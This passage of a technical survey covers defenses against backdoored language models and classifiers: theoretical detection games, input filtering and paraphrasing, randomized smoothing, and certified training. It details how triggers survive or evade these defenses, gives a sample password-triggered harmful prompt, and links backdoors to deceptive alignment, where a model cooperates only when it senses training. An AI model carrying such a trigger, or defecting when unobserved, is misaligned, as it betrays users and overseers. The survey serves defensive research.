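1. The attacker, who knows the defense, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from *F*.
2. Chance draws the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
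3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from *F*. It must disagree with *f* at *x*\*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either *f* and a random input, or *f*\* and *x*\*. The defender sees the function's full description and has to decide which of the two it is.

A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defense wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

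The defender can win this game only because the trigger in step 2 is random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original, and the defender could not tell from the functions which one it was.

| | Goldwasser and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the task | Nature | The attacker |
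| Who picks the input | The attacker | Chance |
| Defender's access | Black-box | White-box |
| Noise in the right answers | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Trusted examples | Some methods need them | None |
| Defender's goal | An answer the attacker could not influence | Deciding whether the input is the trigger |

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of zeros and ones. For example, straight lines that divide a plane into a 0 side and a 1 side can label three points that aren't in a row in all eight ways. They can't label any set of four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3.

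For a class of VC dimension *d* and a defender with unlimited computing power, the best possible confidence is 1 minus a constant times *d*ε, and never less than one-half, which guessing achieves. Christiano and colleagues' proof shows that some defense always achieves at least 1 − 15*d*ε, and that no defense can guarantee more than 1 − ½(*d* − 1)ε or one-half, whichever is larger.

### The voting defense

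The defense that achieves this bound relearns the function from its own answers. Take a small class with *d* = 10 and a backdoor that changes one answer in 10,000. The defender proceeds in three steps:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs, here 2,000, and record the suspect function's answers to them.
2. Give a learning algorithm only these records and have it predict the answer to the input in question.
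3. Repeat with fresh inputs many times. If most of the predictions disagree with the suspect function's own answer, reject the input as a trigger.

A batch of 2,000 inputs has at most a one-in-five chance of including any that the attacker changed. In most batches, the learner therefore trains only on answers that match the original function's, and it predicts the original answer to the trigger. A batch must be small enough to usually contain no changed inputs and large enough to learn from, and the VC dimension determines whether any size meets both requirements. In this example, the learner errs at most 0.5% of the time, and the defender wins at least 98.5% of games. No defense could guarantee more than about 99.96%. All the votes come from the suspect function itself, unlike in defenses that compare models from different suppliers.

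A neural network's VC dimension is at least of the order of its number of parameters, so *d* could be one billion for a large network. The same 98.5% guarantee would then hold only for backdoors that affect no more than one input in a trillion. If the backdoor may affect one input in a billion, there is an attacker against whom no defense does better than a coin flip. These are worst cases over everything the class can express, and real networks learn from far fewer examples than their VC dimension suggests. The voting defense would benefit from that too, but the theorem does not establish by how much.

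Christiano and colleagues also analyze a defense that doesn't require relearning. It samples a function from the neighborhood of the suspect one, with closer functions more likely, and checks whether the two agree on the input. A well-chosen neighborhood is large enough to be almost the same around *f*\* as around *f*, but small enough that its functions are still accurate. The guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor, but the defender needs only one sample instead of many rounds of learning.

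### Where defense is fast and where it is impossible

The learning algorithm in the voting defense takes exponential time, but the defender can replace it with an efficient one for any class that has one. Every class that can be learned efficiently can therefore be defended efficiently. Defense is sometimes easier than learning, and decision trees are the best example, at least when all inputs are equally likely.

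In a decision tree, an input passes from question to question until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A leaf reached after *k* different questions receives a fraction 2^(−*k*) of all inputs. The defender runs the tree once and rejects the input if its leaf is too deep. With at most 1,000 leaves and a target of 99% confidence, the cutoff is 17 questions.

This works because an honest tree with so few leaves rarely sends a random input to a very deep leaf. If the original tree sent the trigger to a shallow leaf, the backdoored tree has to send it to a deep one. Otherwise it would give the wrong answer on a large share of inputs, and the attacker would exceed ε. In this example ε has to be below one in ten billion.

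Christiano and colleagues call such a defense mechanistic because it examines how the function computed its answer and never runs the function on other inputs. This defense is hard to extend. For example, in formulas built from *and* and *or*, checking for steps that receive an unusual combination of values can fail. One backdoored formula differs from the original on a single input, yet on random inputs each of its steps receives every combination at least one time in eight. The defender would have to rewrite the formula before this check could find anything unusual.

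Christiano and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defense exists for general circuits, meaning arbitrary programs of reasonable size. Their proof combines the kind of scrambling that also hides backdoors from auditors with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The defender cannot predict the right answer, and the scrambling conceals the one input where the answer has changed. Having the input is an advantage, but it does not guarantee a defense, because in this case a defender with limited computing power who holds both the full circuit and the trigger still does only negligibly better than guessing.

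The attacker in that proof writes the function directly. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that someone who only poisons training data cannot do this. If the rule that defines the trigger reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, the model has to learn the rule from them. A defender with as many labeled examples could run the same training and learn it too, so the model cannot learn a rule that is too hard for that defender.

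Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a sequence of numbers, the models learned the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all the positions using secret weights, both models and defenders stayed close to 50%. For each of three kinds of backdoor from earlier research, triggered by sentence structure, writing style or patterns of words, the models' and defenders' accuracy differed by at most two percentage points on average.

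This removes the cryptographic obstacle for the most common way of planting a backdoor. But the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger usually has none. In one set of tests, Kaneko obtained examples with an existing tool that searches a model for its trigger. The tool worked well for simple triggers but mostly failed when the trigger required ten separate strings to appear together. When no examples are available, Kaneko considers removal without detection the natural response.

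### From the theorems to language models

Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantees would carry over to a language model only if the defender could replace a request with other requests, each of which looks typical no matter what the original was, and then work out the original's answer from the answers to those requests. This is possible for addition. In the date case, the defender would have to turn a request for a login page into several requests for unrelated code and assemble a login page from the results. Nobody knows how to do that, and Vafa and colleagues list as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible "in any meaningful way".

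Paraphrasing an input is no substitute, because the paraphrases keep its topic, and an attacker who controls the model's behavior on that topic controls the answers to all of them. Adding random noise to an input has the same weakness, since the attacker can corrupt the model's outputs on all nearby inputs.

The proofs also need a defined distribution of inputs to average over. The results on linear functions and polynomials assume that inputs are uniform over a known region, but no one can write down the distribution of requests to a chat model. A developer could use logged traffic instead, but traffic changes, and the date case depends on such a change. When the year changes, the share of inputs containing the trigger goes from none to nearly all. The coding model is then no longer reliable on average, as all of these mitigators require. The defender could discover this by checking fresh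 examples, but only by recognizing the insecure code.

Christiano and colleagues' game comes closest to the password case, because the relevant output can be a single bit, whether the model refuses or complies. Informally, the voting defense makes sense there, because a copy trained only on the model's answers to ordinary messages would never encounter the password and would probably go on refusing harmful requests that contain it. But the theorem doesn't cover this case, because the game draws the trigger from ordinary inputs and the attacker chose a string that ordinary users never type. Training even one such copy of a large model would also be very expensive.

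The voting defense fails when the backdoor's trigger is a topic. If the topic comes up in one conversation in 1,000, each copy has to learn from a batch of about 200 conversations to have a good chance of avoiding it. That is far too few to learn how an agent should behave. Larger batches would include the topic, and the copies would learn to leak data.

None of this contradicts Goldwasser and colleagues, who describe their results as "preliminary" evidence that such techniques could work on real models in the future. They say further research should mainly look for broader families of real-world data with the right structure. They also suggest using the model's internals, which their methods ignore.

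### Backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues designed their game with deceptive alignment in mind. This is the possibility that an advanced AI system learns to cooperate when subtle cues suggest that it is in training, and stops cooperating when those cues are missing. A model could develop this behavior without anyone planting it. In the analogy, the original function *f* is a fully cooperative model, *f*\* is the deceptive one, the distribution of inputs is the training data, and the trigger is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating.

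Parts of the analogy work well. Developers can monitor a model while it runs, so it is reasonable to assume that the defender sees the actual input. We also have reason to expect a small ε, since training would tend to correct a model that misbehaved on many training inputs. On a quick reading, the VC dimension theorem would then imply that defense is possible.

The weak point is the assumption that the trigger is random. The inputs on which a deceptive model would stop cooperating depend on its architecture and training, and perhaps on its own reasoning about whether anyone is watching, rather than on chance. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this and doubt that their voting defense would carry over, because it relearns the model's behavior from examples, and a similar learning process produced the deception. They think sampling from the neighborhood of the suspect model is somewhat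 more promising, because it might catch odd behavior that doesn't look like a small random change to a clean model.

They are more hopeful about mechanistic defenses. A deceptive model must somehow detect that it is no longer in training, and the part of the computation that does this would be active on the trigger and inactive on most other inputs. A defense that identified this part would not depend on how the trigger arose. There are few examples of such defenses so far, and a decision tree is far easier to interpret than a neural network.

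The impossibility result for circuits is less of a threat for trained networks. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic scrambling, although trained networks are hard to understand in a looser sense. Developers also have the training data and can watch the whole training process. In the circuit proof, a defender with the original secret key could easily detect the trigger, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that knowing how a model was trained might help in a similar way.

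## Rewriting and filtering the input

The proofs about removing backdoors need inputs with a mathematical structure that ordinary language lacks. Someone running a chat model can still try something much cruder: change the wording of each input before the model reads it, and hope that the trigger does not survive. This takes only black-box access. If *r* is the rewriting step, the system computes π(*r*(*o*)) instead of π(*o*), and the defense works under three conditions:

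1. *r*(*o*) does not contain the trigger.
2. *r*(*o*) means the same as *o*, so the model can still do its task.
3. *r* never adds a trigger to an input that had none.

All rewriting defenses assume that the trigger lies in the input's wording, so that rewriting can remove the trigger and keep the meaning. If the trigger lies in the meaning instead, a better rewriting model doesn't help, because it preserves the meaning, and the trigger with it, more faithfully.

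### Deleting words that do not fit

When Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, designed the best-known filter, most triggers for text models were words or sentences dropped into places where they didn't belong. A language model gives such text a low probability, which shows up as high perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens,

PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)),

where *p* is the probability that the language model assigns to each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to pick from 50 equally likely tokens. ONION measures perplexity with GPT-2, a small early model, and works as follows:

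1. Compute the perplexity *P*₀ of the whole text.
2. For each word *i*, compute the perplexity *P*ᵢ of the text without that word.
3. Give the word a suspicion score of *P*₀ − *P*ᵢ.
4. Delete every word whose score is above a threshold, and pass the rest to the suspect model.

For example, deleting "cf" from "I really love cf this 3D movie" lowers the sentence's perplexity a lot. The defender sets the threshold on clean text, as low as possible without hurting accuracy. A message of 300 words takes 301 perplexity calculations, though on a much smaller model than the one being defended.

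Qi and colleagues tested ONION on text classifiers of the time, such as BERT. ONION reduced the attack success rate by an average of 56 percentage points and accuracy on clean inputs by about one. For BERT on movie reviews, the defense worked only when it deleted the trigger word. ONION missed the trigger in 222 of 912 triggered inputs, and the attack succeeded on all 222. When ONION did delete the trigger, the attacker still got the desired label 18% of the time.

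ONION's scores for trigger words and harmless words overlap. The trigger "mb" scored 86.88 in one sentence, and the harmless word "soccer" scored 86.90 in another. "Jagger" scored 85.85 in a sentence about the singer's acting, and ONION deleted all three words. A classifier can usually tell whether a review is positive without a name like "Jagger", but an agent needs the recipient's name to send an email.

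Accuracy can also fall by far more than one point. In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023), ONION cut attack success on movie reviews from 100% to 29.3%, but accuracy fell from 95.3% to 56.2%, barely better than chance. A stricter threshold might explain the larger drop.

A filter that needs less compute measures the perplexity once and rejects the whole message if it is too high. *ArtPrompt* (2024) used a cutoff of about 176, the highest value in a standard set of harmful requests. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) calls such filters appealing because legitimate users rarely write improbable text, though this depends on what they write. *Hidden Killer* (2021), a study of backdoors triggered by sentence structure, also measured perplexity with GPT-2. Ordinary sentences from movie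 reviews averaged 224, above that cutoff. Sentences rewritten to contain the trigger averaged 187, so by this measure they were more natural than the ordinary ones.

Defenders can also filter what an agent stores in long-term memory. *MemPoison* (2026) checked each entry's perplexity before the agent stored it. A strict cutoff suppressed some older attacks, but it was less effective against the study's newer attack unless it also made the agent noticeably less useful.

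### Translating, paraphrasing and retokenizing

Back-translation sends the text into another language and back again, which often removes a meaningless string. With Chinese as the intermediate language, *Hidden Killer* found that attack success on BERT fell from 100% to 50% for rare words and from 100% to 54% for an inserted sentence, but only from 98% to 92% for the sentence-structure trigger. Clean accuracy dropped by 6 to 10 points, which *Hidden Killer* considers too much for practical use. With French, *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks* measured a fall in attack success from 100% to 42.2% on movie reviews, with a 9.5-point drop in accuracy. Machine translation has improved since then, which should reduce the accuracy loss, but a more faithful translation may also preserve more of the trigger.

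A second language model can paraphrase the input instead. It must rewrite the whole text before the protected model can start answering, so the delay grows with the length of the input. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ParaFuzz*, found that the instructions to the paraphrasing model matter a lot. When they asked ChatGPT only for a paraphrase, it swapped a few words for synonyms. In their examples, this left the triggers in place, whether the trigger was an inserted word, a biblical style or a sentence structure.

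Yan and colleagues used paraphrasing as a test: if the classifier's label changed after rewriting, they treated the input as triggered. To find better paraphrasing instructions, their program varied the wording, scored each version on clean examples and on examples with a stand-in trigger, and kept the versions that caught more triggered examples. One prompt that worked against the biblical-style trigger asked for text "gossiping like a school girl". Their average F1 score, which combines the share of triggered inputs caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 90.1%, against 80.3% for ONION.

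Paraphrasing the input is acceptable if all that matters is whether a review is positive, but it would work poorly for a contract, where the exact wording matters. A paraphrasing model can also treat the trigger as content. One test input contained the trigger phrase "mostly fixer embodiment conscience", and ChatGPT rewrote the sentence as "Nice little book, mostly for fixing your conscience."

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested paraphrasing against adversarial strings, which are not backdoor triggers but look much like passwords. Paraphrasing reduced attack success on two chat models to nearly what it was without the strings, but here too the answers got worse. The paper therefore recommends paraphrasing only the inputs that a detector has flagged, so that a false alarm leads to a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal.

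Retokenization keeps every character and changes only how the text is cut into tokens. Many tokenizers start from single characters and repeatedly merge pieces that often appear together. The version in *ArtPrompt* skips 20% of these merges at random, so a familiar word may reach the model in several fragments. Retokenization takes almost no time and preserves names and numbers, but a model may handle unusual fragments less well.

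Randomly skipping tokenizer merges can only work if the backdoor depends on exact tokens, and many backdoors also respond to variants of their trigger. Even when the exact tokens matter, the trigger can get through. If each merge has an independent 20% chance of being skipped, a token that takes five merges to build still forms about a third of the time, and an attacker who uses the trigger as a password can just send the message again.

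### One prompt for each case

The table shows an invented prompt for each example case, with a paraphrase that a competent model might produce.

| Case | Original prompt | Paraphrase | Trigger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | "vq7trelb How do I get into my neighbor's email account?" | "What would let someone read a neighbor's email?" | Gone |
| Date | "It is March 2027. Write a function that finds a customer by name in our database." | "The date is March 2027. Please write code to look up a customer record by name." | Still there |
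| Topic | "Check my inbox and list the documents I need for my tax audit." | "Go through my email and tell me which papers the audit of my taxes requires." | Still there |

In the password case, the paraphrasing model will probably drop the string because it carries no meaning, so the chat model will receive an ordinary harmful request and refuse it. However, a paraphrasing model told to preserve everything might copy the string as if it were a reference number.

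In the date case, a paraphrase without the year would be unfaithful. The user may need the year, for instance to get code for the current version of a library. In the topic case, the topic is even harder to remove, because the tax audit is the task itself.

### Results on chat models since 2025

More recent tests on chat models suggest that these defenses catch even passwords less reliably than the table implies. *Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used ONION and back-translation as baselines for its own detector, testing them on versions of Llama, Mistral and GPT-3.5-turbo with password backdoors. The ONION detector raised an alarm if deleting some word lowered the perplexity enough. The back-translation detector translated the prompt into German and back, and raised an alarm if the model's answer changed enough. Yi and colleagues compared the detectors at a false positive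 rate of 5%.

On one set of harmful requests, ONION caught 4% of prompts with a single-word trigger, 62% with a phrase and 71% with a long trigger. On Llama 3.1, back-translation caught 56%, 24% and 99%, respectively. Yi and colleagues also tested five models whose backdoors came from poisoned human feedback, as in Rando and Tramèr's work. ONION's detection rate on these ranged from 9% to 100%, depending on the password, which the attacker chooses.

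These detection rates may understate how often rewriting would have removed the trigger, since a detector also has to tell a changed answer from normal variation. ONION caught 46% of triggered prompts, averaged over the single-word, phrase and long triggers, so under the plan to paraphrase only flagged inputs, more than half would have reached the model unchanged.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, measured what happens when ONION edits the prompt and the model answers the edited version. They trained Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B on data of which 20% was poisoned, and GPT-4o judged the answers to 218 instructions. With abusive replies as the payload, attack success changed as follows:

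| Trigger | Llama2-7B, without and with ONION | Qwen3-8B, without and with ONION |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 83.5% → 29.4% | 48.6% → 33.5% |
| Inserted sentence | 96.3% → 80.6% | 82.1% → 77.7% |
| Sentence structure | 96.3% → 86.6% | 87.6% → 83.4% |
| GPT-4o's writing style | 83.5% → 53.7% | 60.6% → 31.8% |

The filter did little harm to ordinary use. The share of clean instructions that the models followed correctly never fell by more than four points. The filter works best on the rare-word trigger, as expected from its design, but a 29% attack success rate is still far too high if the attacker can keep trying. The drop for GPT-4o's style is surprising. It may occur because deleting words disturbs the style.

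When the payload was an unjustified refusal, ONION sometimes increased attack success. On Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 42.2% to 60.6% for the rare word and from 35.8% to 55.0% for GPT-4o's style. The deletions may have made some instructions nonsensical, leading the model to decline them.

### Triggers that survive a rewrite

Rewriting the input can in principle remove triggers based on sentence structure or style, but a light paraphrase often leaves them intact, and word filters target individual words instead. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor triggered by text in the style of the Bible or of poetry, which succeeds more than 90% of the time and strongly resists ONION. A defender who suspects a sentence-structure trigger can rewrite every sentence into one common pattern. When *Hidden Killer* tested this against its own trigger, the success rate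 fell from 98% to 62%, but accuracy dropped by 9 to 12 points. The method was less effective than back-translation against the rare-word attack.

Rewriting can also add a trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023) lists backdoors that respond to the formal phrasing of back-translated text. In *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool*, the trigger is the style in which a particular language model rewrites text. Kim and Lee's last row describes a backdoor of this kind. A defender who used GPT-4o to paraphrase those models' inputs would probably turn every clean message into a triggered one. Without a defense, triggered messages produced abusive replies 61% to 84% of the time.

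The defender can reduce this risk by choosing the rewriting model after the suspect model's weights are fixed, keeping the choice secret and switching between several models. But the rewriting model may have a backdoor of its own, which could make it change the request or insert the trigger before the input reaches the suspect model. ONION is safer in this respect because it only deletes words, so a tampered scoring model could let a trigger through but could hardly add one.

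Rewriting or filtering the input cannot remove a trigger that is a topic, as in the tax audit example. The backdoor triggers in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also included topics such as Joe Biden, OpenAI and abortion.

A trigger can also be spread over a conversation. Chen and colleagues describe backdoors in chat models that respond to a combination of subjects raised in different turns, so a filter that checks each message separately may find nothing wrong. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, tested four models, including Llama-2 and DeepSeek-R1, whose backdoors respond to an ordinary word in the model's own previous answer rather than in the user's message. After the word appeared, the models complied with 84% to 100% of harmful requests. The range was the same with ONION and 71% to 100% with back-translation.

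These defenses look for the trigger in the user's messages, which did not contain it. A defense could instead rewrite the whole conversation, including the model's answers, each time the user sends a message. That takes more computation with every turn, and a paraphrase may well keep the trigger if it is an ordinary word that fits its context. Zhang and colleagues note that the attack cannot work where the model keeps no history, so an operator who does not need the history can more simply turn it off.

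For models that process speech, the trigger may not be in the text. In Krčo, Dodd and colleagues' *You Are the Trigger* (2026), the trigger is one person's natural voice. The backdoor activated on 90.2% of that person's recordings in one speech recognition model and 97.0% in another, and on at most 1.7% of other speakers' recordings. Some of the compromised models added a harmful instruction to the transcript, and agents built on GPT-4o and Claude then followed it in up to 87.5% of cases.

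A text filter placed after the speech model acts too late, because the payload is by then a plain instruction in the transcript and a faithful paraphrase will preserve it. The defender has to rewrite the audio instead. The audio equivalent of paraphrasing is voice anonymization, which changes the voice but keeps the words. Krčo and colleagues found that anonymization made the backdoor activate less often, but an adaptive attacker got around it.

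### Code, names and numbers

Much of what people send to a model has to arrive unchanged. To run ONION on source code, *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) had to replace GPT-2 with a model trained on code. Even a well-chosen deletion can break a program, because the rest of the code may depend on the oddly named variable that was deleted. A paraphrase that changed a bank account number would be worse, because the mistake might go unnoticed.

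A defender can replace code, names, numbers and file paths with placeholders, paraphrase the surrounding text and then restore the originals. This preserves the details, including any trigger among them. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned responded to an ordinary-looking file path, which a careful rewriting tool would leave unchanged.

Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by adding to the prompt instead of rewriting it. Their method picks out the prompt's main words, looks them up in a dictionary and puts the neutral definitions in front of the prompt. This preserves every name and number, but also the trigger. They hope the added text draws the model's attention away from the trigger. They report cuts in attack success of up to 98%, but only when the definitions were combined with a change to the model's weights.

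### Passing on only what the task needs

The strongest reply to these objections is to give up preserving the whole meaning of a message. Most tasks need only part of it, so an operator can define an input schema, a fixed list of fields, and discard everything else. The operator can then design the filter around what the task requires, without needing it to recognize triggers.

A schema that limits what reaches the model can help in the date case. If a coding tool passes on only the programming language, the purpose of the function and the types of its inputs, the model never sees the stated year. But a copyright notice or version number in the surrounding code can also reveal the year. The defender can strip those too, which makes the generated code somewhat worse, but only after thinking of dates as a possible trigger. The method works without knowledge of the trigger only to the extent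 that the schema is strict.

A trigger is harder to remove from the input when it is a topic. A request to search an inbox needs a field for search terms such as "tax audit", and the agent then reads emails that discuss the same subject at length. The operator could split the work so that the model reading the emails has no tool for sending anything, but that limits permissions rather than changing the input.

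A schema has to discard text, because a model can still act on text that is only labeled as data. StruQ, a defense against prompt injection, puts instructions and data in separate marked fields and trains the model to obey only the instructions. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) tested StruQ on three backdoored models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Attempts to extract the models' hidden instructions still succeeded 74% to 89% of the time, because the models read the trigger in the data field. Against a weaker backdoor, StruQ cut attack success from about 70% to about 7%.

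Fields that accept only values from a fixed list are much safer than free text. If a customer service system has four fields with ten permitted values each, the model can receive only 10,000 different inputs. A password cannot get through, and a topic can get through only if it is on a list. The operator can run the model on all 10,000 inputs several times each before deployment, which is impossible with free text. However, someone still has to recognize the payload among the answers, and few language model tasks can be specified using four short lists.

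## Adding random noise and averaging the answers

Randomized smoothing makes many randomly altered copies of an input, runs the model on each and returns the most common answer. This takes more computing power than rewriting the input once, but it does not rely on a single rewrite to remove the trigger. The technique needs only black-box access and, unlike most runtime defenses, comes with a mathematical guarantee that small changes to the input will not change the answer. The guarantee does not cover whether the answer is right, which matters more than stability when the model is untrusted.

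### The certified radius

Researchers developed smoothing to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard result. Take a classifier *f* and an image *x*, written as a list of brightness values between 0 and 1. The smoothed classifier *g* returns

*g*(*x*) = the class *c* with the highest Pr[*f*(*x* + ε) = *c*], where ε ~ N(0, σ²*I*).

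In practice, the defender adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, runs *f*, repeats this many times and takes a vote. If the most common answer has probability *p*_A and the runner-up has probability *p*_B, then *g* gives the same answer on every input within a distance

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

of *x*. Distance here is ordinary straight-line distance, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations.

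Suppose σ is 0.5, *p*_A is 0.9 and *p*_B is 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so *R* is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. An attacker could change one value by 64% of its full range, or 100 values by 6.4% each, without changing the smoothed answer. On a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, the noise moves the input by about 194 units, some 300 times the certified radius.

The proof compares the noisy copies of *x* with the noisy copies of the attacker's version. If the attacker's change δ is small compared with σ, the two distributions overlap so much that no classifier's answers can differ much between them. With two classes, the worst possible classifier still gives the original answer with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. In the example, a change of 0.3 can lower this probability from 90% to about 75%. The change must reach 0.64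 before the probability can fall to 50%, where the vote may flip.

The certificate covers only *g*, so *f* may still change its answer inside the radius. It holds with high probability rather than certainty because the defender has to estimate *p*_A and *p*_B from samples. It guarantees nothing outside the radius, and Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from these two probabilities alone. The formula also doesn't depend on the correct answer, so a certified answer can be wrong.

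Noise also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 kinds of object, the smoothed classifier's answer was both correct and certified to a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images, and to a radius of 3 for 12%. Without any attack, its accuracy was 67% at the noise level that worked best for the smaller radius and 44% at the level that worked best for the larger one.

### Smoothing a model from an untrusted trainer

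The theorem places no conditions on *f*, so it applies to a backdoored model as well as to an honest one. In their 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues therefore analyzed smoothing as a possible remedy for the problem they had just demonstrated. They call it evaluation-time immunization. Their version handles a model *h* that outputs a number between −1 and 1, and it averages the outputs instead of taking a vote:

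*h̃*(*x*) = the average of *h*(*x* + *t*), where *t* ~ N(0, σ²*I*).

Smoothing has proven bounds on stability and accuracy. For any two inputs *x* and *y*, the smoothed outputs differ by at most (*e*√2/σ)·‖*x* − *y*‖. The average error of *h̃* is at most 2*L*σ√*d* larger than that of *h*, where *d* is the number of input values and *L* limits how quickly the true answer changes as the input moves. The accuracy bound also requires inputs that are uniform over some region, while the stability bound holds without any assumptions, however malicious *h* is. A defender can therefore smooth *h*, rely on the stability bound, and then check accuracy on labeled examples.

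These bounds are demanding. Suppose a trigger moves the input by 0.1 and the defender wants the output to move by at most 0.25. Then σ has to be about 1.5, or 15 times the size of the trigger. With 10,000 input values, the average error could grow by up to about 308*L*. To keep that increase below 0.1, the task has to be very smooth, with the true answer changing by at most about 0.0003 per unit of distance. The number of queries does not depend on the size of the input, but estimating the average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence still takes about 1,060 queries, and estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 106,000.

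The larger difficulty is choosing σ. The defender has to know roughly how far a trigger can move the input, which is hard to know before anyone has found the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues call this assumption crucial. A malicious trainer who knows the noise level can design a trigger that changes the input more than the noise can cover. In the extreme case, the noise needed to neutralize the backdoor would make the model useless on clean inputs. They warn that the method "does not provide absolute immunity", but suggest that a defender should be able to spot very large changes by other means. That is plausible when the trigger is a large patch on a photograph, but less so when it is a question about a tax audit.

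### Corrupting the whole neighborhood

Knowing the size of the trigger would still not be enough to make smoothing work. In *Oblivious Defense*, Goldwasser and colleagues point out that smoothing assumes the model is right at most points near the input. This is reasonable for adversarial examples, where the model was trained honestly and the attacker has found an isolated point where it is wrong. But someone who plants a backdoor during training also controls what the model does at the nearby points, and can make it wrong at all of them.

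Their example is a tax authority that buys a model to screen tax filings for fraud. The seller might run a secret service in which a tiny change to how the address is written gets any fraudulent filing approved. Smoothing might stop this, because most filings close to the altered one still get correct answers, which can outweigh the wrong one. The seller might instead keep a secret list of favored people whose filings always pass. Smoothing fails if the model approves a favored person's filing and everything that resembles it, because every noisy copy then gets the same wrong answer.

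This corruption barely lowers measured accuracy. If inputs fill a ball in 100 dimensions and the attacker corrupts a ball half as wide around one target, the corrupted part is less than one part in 10³⁰ of the whole, so tests on random inputs would almost certainly miss it. The objection is therefore compatible with the 2022 accuracy bound, which limits the average error but allows any error on a particular person's filing.

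A corrupted answer may even get a larger certified radius than an honest one, because the certificate measures the answer's stability under noise, not the model's honesty. An honest model's answers vary a little under noise, as in the example where *p*_A was 0.9 and the radius 0.64. If the attacker has arranged for 99.9% of noisy copies to get the same wrong answer, the certified radius at the same noise level is about 1.55.

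An attacker can also defeat smoothing without full control of training. Goldwasser and colleagues cite work in which poisoned data did so even though the training algorithm had not been tampered with. Their own self-correction method, where it applies, avoids this problem by querying random points far from the input.

### Certifying the training process

Some certificates cover backdoors, but they apply to the process that produces a model. They certify how much an attacker would have to change the training data to change the final answer.

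Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, explain why noise on the test input alone is not enough for this: the model has already learned the trigger. Their method adds random noise to the whole training set, trains a classifier on the result, repeats this many times and lets the classifiers vote. If the attacker altered training examples by δ₁, …, δ_*r*, the smoothed prediction is the same as it would have been without the trigger patterns, provided that

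√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_*r*‖²) < *R*.

The limit applies to the total change, so an attacker who alters four times as many examples can change each one only half as much. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) tried a similar approach on handwritten digits and concluded that it was feasible in theory but had "limited effectiveness".

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) improves the method by combining the noise with random subsampling, so that each classifier trains on only a few examples. If 1% of a training set is poisoned and each classifier sees 50 random examples from it, about 61% of the classifiers see no poison. On a task of telling ones from sevens, RAB could certify almost nothing once more than 0.5% of the examples were poisoned. With 2% poisoned, Rose and Oprea still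 certified over 45% of answers as correct and unaffected by the poison. They trained 10,000 classifiers for this task and 1,000 for a task with small color photographs. Those models are tiny, and training even 1,000 large language models to certify an answer would be impractical.

A simpler approach is to split the training data into separate parts, train one model on each and take a vote. A poisoned example can then affect only one model. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that such votes rely on the attacker poisoning few examples compared with the size of the training set. But even a small share of poisoned examples can change many votes. In the worst case, withstanding the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used takes at least 501 models, each trained on about 0.2% of the data, even if all the models would otherwise agree. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor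 Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* describes a way to avoid running every model on every input. The voting models relabel the training data, and the defender trains a single new model on the new labels. However, the simple vote-counting argument no longer covers the new model's answers.

*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) adapts the vote to text by splitting sentences instead of datasets. A fixed rule assigns every word to one of several groups, and each model receives only the words in its own group, both in training and when it classifies a new text. With nine groups, a trigger made of four different words can reach at most four models, and the other five outvote them if they agree. The guarantee therefore covers only triggers up to a certain length. Using more groups raises that limit, but each model then receives fewer words, and the defender has to train more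 models. A model that receives only a ninth of the words in a news story may still recognize it as sports, but it could hardly follow an instruction.

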